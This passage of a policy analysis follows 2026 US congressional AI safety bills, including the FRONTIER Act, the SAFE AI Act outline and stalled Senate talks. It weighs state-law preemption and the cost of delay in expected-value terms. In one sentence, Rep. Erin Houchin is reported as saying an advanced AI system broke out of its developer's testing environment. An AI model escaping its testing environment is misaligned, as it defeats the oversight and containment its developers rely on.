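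Most of the published reaction was warmer than in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected the bill to be hard to pass, but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Leicht thought the bill was "worth going for". Because Trahan is a sponsor, her office's collection leaves out hostile reviews, but it includes requests for changes. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

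### The Senate talks and the election

The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there in September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, had hoped the committee would hold a markup that month to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted new language on containing dangerous models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led an appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

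In separate Senate negotiations, Cruz was working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Three months after safety groups rejected preemption, the most likely Senate bill still included it, but the federal powers on offer had become much stronger.

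The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models and how much power the government should have. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) predicted in early September that the bill would face difficulties. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar had confirmed the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress.

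Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, then tried to advance his own AI safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 1 October). The Senate can pass a bill quickly only if no senator objects, so the objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would vote.

The industry super PACs' losses in the election on 3 November should make their threats less frightening to legislators. But the election left Congress only two months to pass bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

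### The terms in November

On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Beyer joined Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, in releasing an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and states could adopt stronger protections. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

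| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July | SAFE AI Act outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | States lose laws on AI development for three years | States lose frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | States may go further than federal law |
| Outside checks | Audits and licensed verifiers for large developers | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Outside reviewers check developers' work |
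| Orders to correct or stop | Court injunctions against developers that break the rules | Commerce Department can suspend a model for 45 or 90 days at a time | Emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million a day; federal and state attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order; federal and state attorneys general | Civil penalties |

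The SAFE AI outline gives the safety groups almost exactly what they asked for on preemption in June. The June draft covered audits in more detail, including who would license the verifiers and what the verifiers would assess. The November sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording, and a strong principle can become much weaker before a bill becomes law, as happened with SB 53.

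The June and November proposals also differ in what they offer supporters of preemption. The June draft would have given them a single national standard and, in return, given safety groups federal rules. The November outline, SAFE AI, would add federal rules and keep the state ones too, so many supporters of preemption may see no reason to vote for it. The White House, which would have to sign the bill unless Congress could override a veto, had asked in March for states to stay out of AI development.

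A law with better terms therefore has a higher expected value only if those terms don't reduce its chance of passing too much. Suppose one law is worth 50 points and has a 10% chance of passing, while a better law is worth 80 points and has a 4% chance. Their expected values are 5 and 3.2. If voters' interest in AI raised the better law's chance to 8%, its expected value would rise to 6.4.

### Whether holding out worked

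The best evidence that refusing worked comes from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. It opposed the June draft because the preemption reached too far, then supported the July bill after the sponsors narrowed it. *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, credits the group's criticism with helping to improve the bill. But Public Knowledge had told the sponsors from the start that it was willing to work with them, so its success better supports refusing the first draft than running advertisements against its author.

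The sponsors might have improved the bill anyway, since they had published a discussion draft to get comments. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the draft to help develop a better bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*.

Events pushed in the same direction. The government suspended Fable 5 eight days after the draft appeared, which gave both safety advocates and companies a reason to want clear emergency powers. According to Erin Houchin, the July bill's cosponsor, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment the same week as the bill. Nobody can separate the effect of these events from that of the groups' pressure. But the events support the bet that time would help, because advocates who expect more frightening incidents have a reason to expect better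 offers.

Leicht's fear that the rejection would scare off allies is harder to test. All six original members stayed and put their names to the July bill, and Maloy, a Republican from outside that group, helped write a new proposal in November. But the FRONTIER Act still had only its original six sponsors in September. These records would not show legislators who decided in June to avoid the subject, so the evidence counts against a large deterrent effect but can't rule out a smaller one.

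Safety groups also had a better fallback than the supporters of preemption, because the state laws would stand if Congress did nothing. Each new state law made inaction by Congress less bad for safety groups and gave companies more reason to want a national standard. This is probably the strongest argument for having waited, and it did not depend on anyone in Congress changing their mind.

Members of Congress proposed terms more favourable to the groups within six months, but the record does not show that holding out produces laws. The decision to wait will look right if the next Congress passes a law that lets states go further. But if it passes one with broad preemption and weak federal duties, the groups will have turned down a better deal in June 2026.

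### What each month of waiting costs

The harm from delaying a federal law depends on how long it remains possible to restrain AI. Suppose the law needs a year after passage to start working, because officials have to write rules and license verifiers, and each month of operation is equally valuable. If AI can be restrained only until June 2028, a law passed in June 2026 would work for 12 months, and each month of delay would lose a twelfth of its benefit. If AI can be restrained until June 2036, the law would work for 108 months, and a month's delay would lose less than 1% of its benefit.

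| | Two-year window | Ten-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost with each month of delay | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| How good a law passed six months later must be, compared with the first | 2 times as good | 1.06 times as good |
| How good a law passed a year later must be | No law would be good enough | 1.13 times as good |

By early December, six months had passed without a federal law. For someone who expects a ten-year window, modestly better terms would easily justify that wait. For someone who expects two years, the next law would have to be at least twice as good as the June draft and pass immediately. A law passed in June 2027 would begin to work just as the window closed.

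These figures assume that the June draft would have passed with safety groups' support, which Leicht doubted. If the groups' support would have raised its chance of passing by only five percentage points, each month's expected loss falls to a twentieth of the figure in the table, or about 0.4% with a short window and 0.05% with a long one. State laws reduce the loss further because they already provide some rules, so each month of delay loses only what the federal proposals alone would add, such as licensed verifiers and a lawful way to suspend a dangerous model.

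The length of the window also determines how much a preemption's expiry date matters. If Congress had enacted the June draft at the end of 2026, states would have regained their powers at the end of 2029, about a year and a half after a two-year window would have closed. An advocate who expected a window that short should therefore have treated the preemption as permanent. With a ten-year window, states would have had six and a half years left to pass stronger laws.

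An advocate with little time should therefore care most about powers that work quickly. Verification would take years to develop, but the secretary of commerce could probably issue emergency orders under the July bill soon after it took effect. AVERI suggests keeping state laws in force until the federal rules are ready, which would remove much of the risk of accepting such a bill. Supporters of a single national standard would only have to wait longer for it, so this is a better demand to hold out for than dropping preemption altogether.
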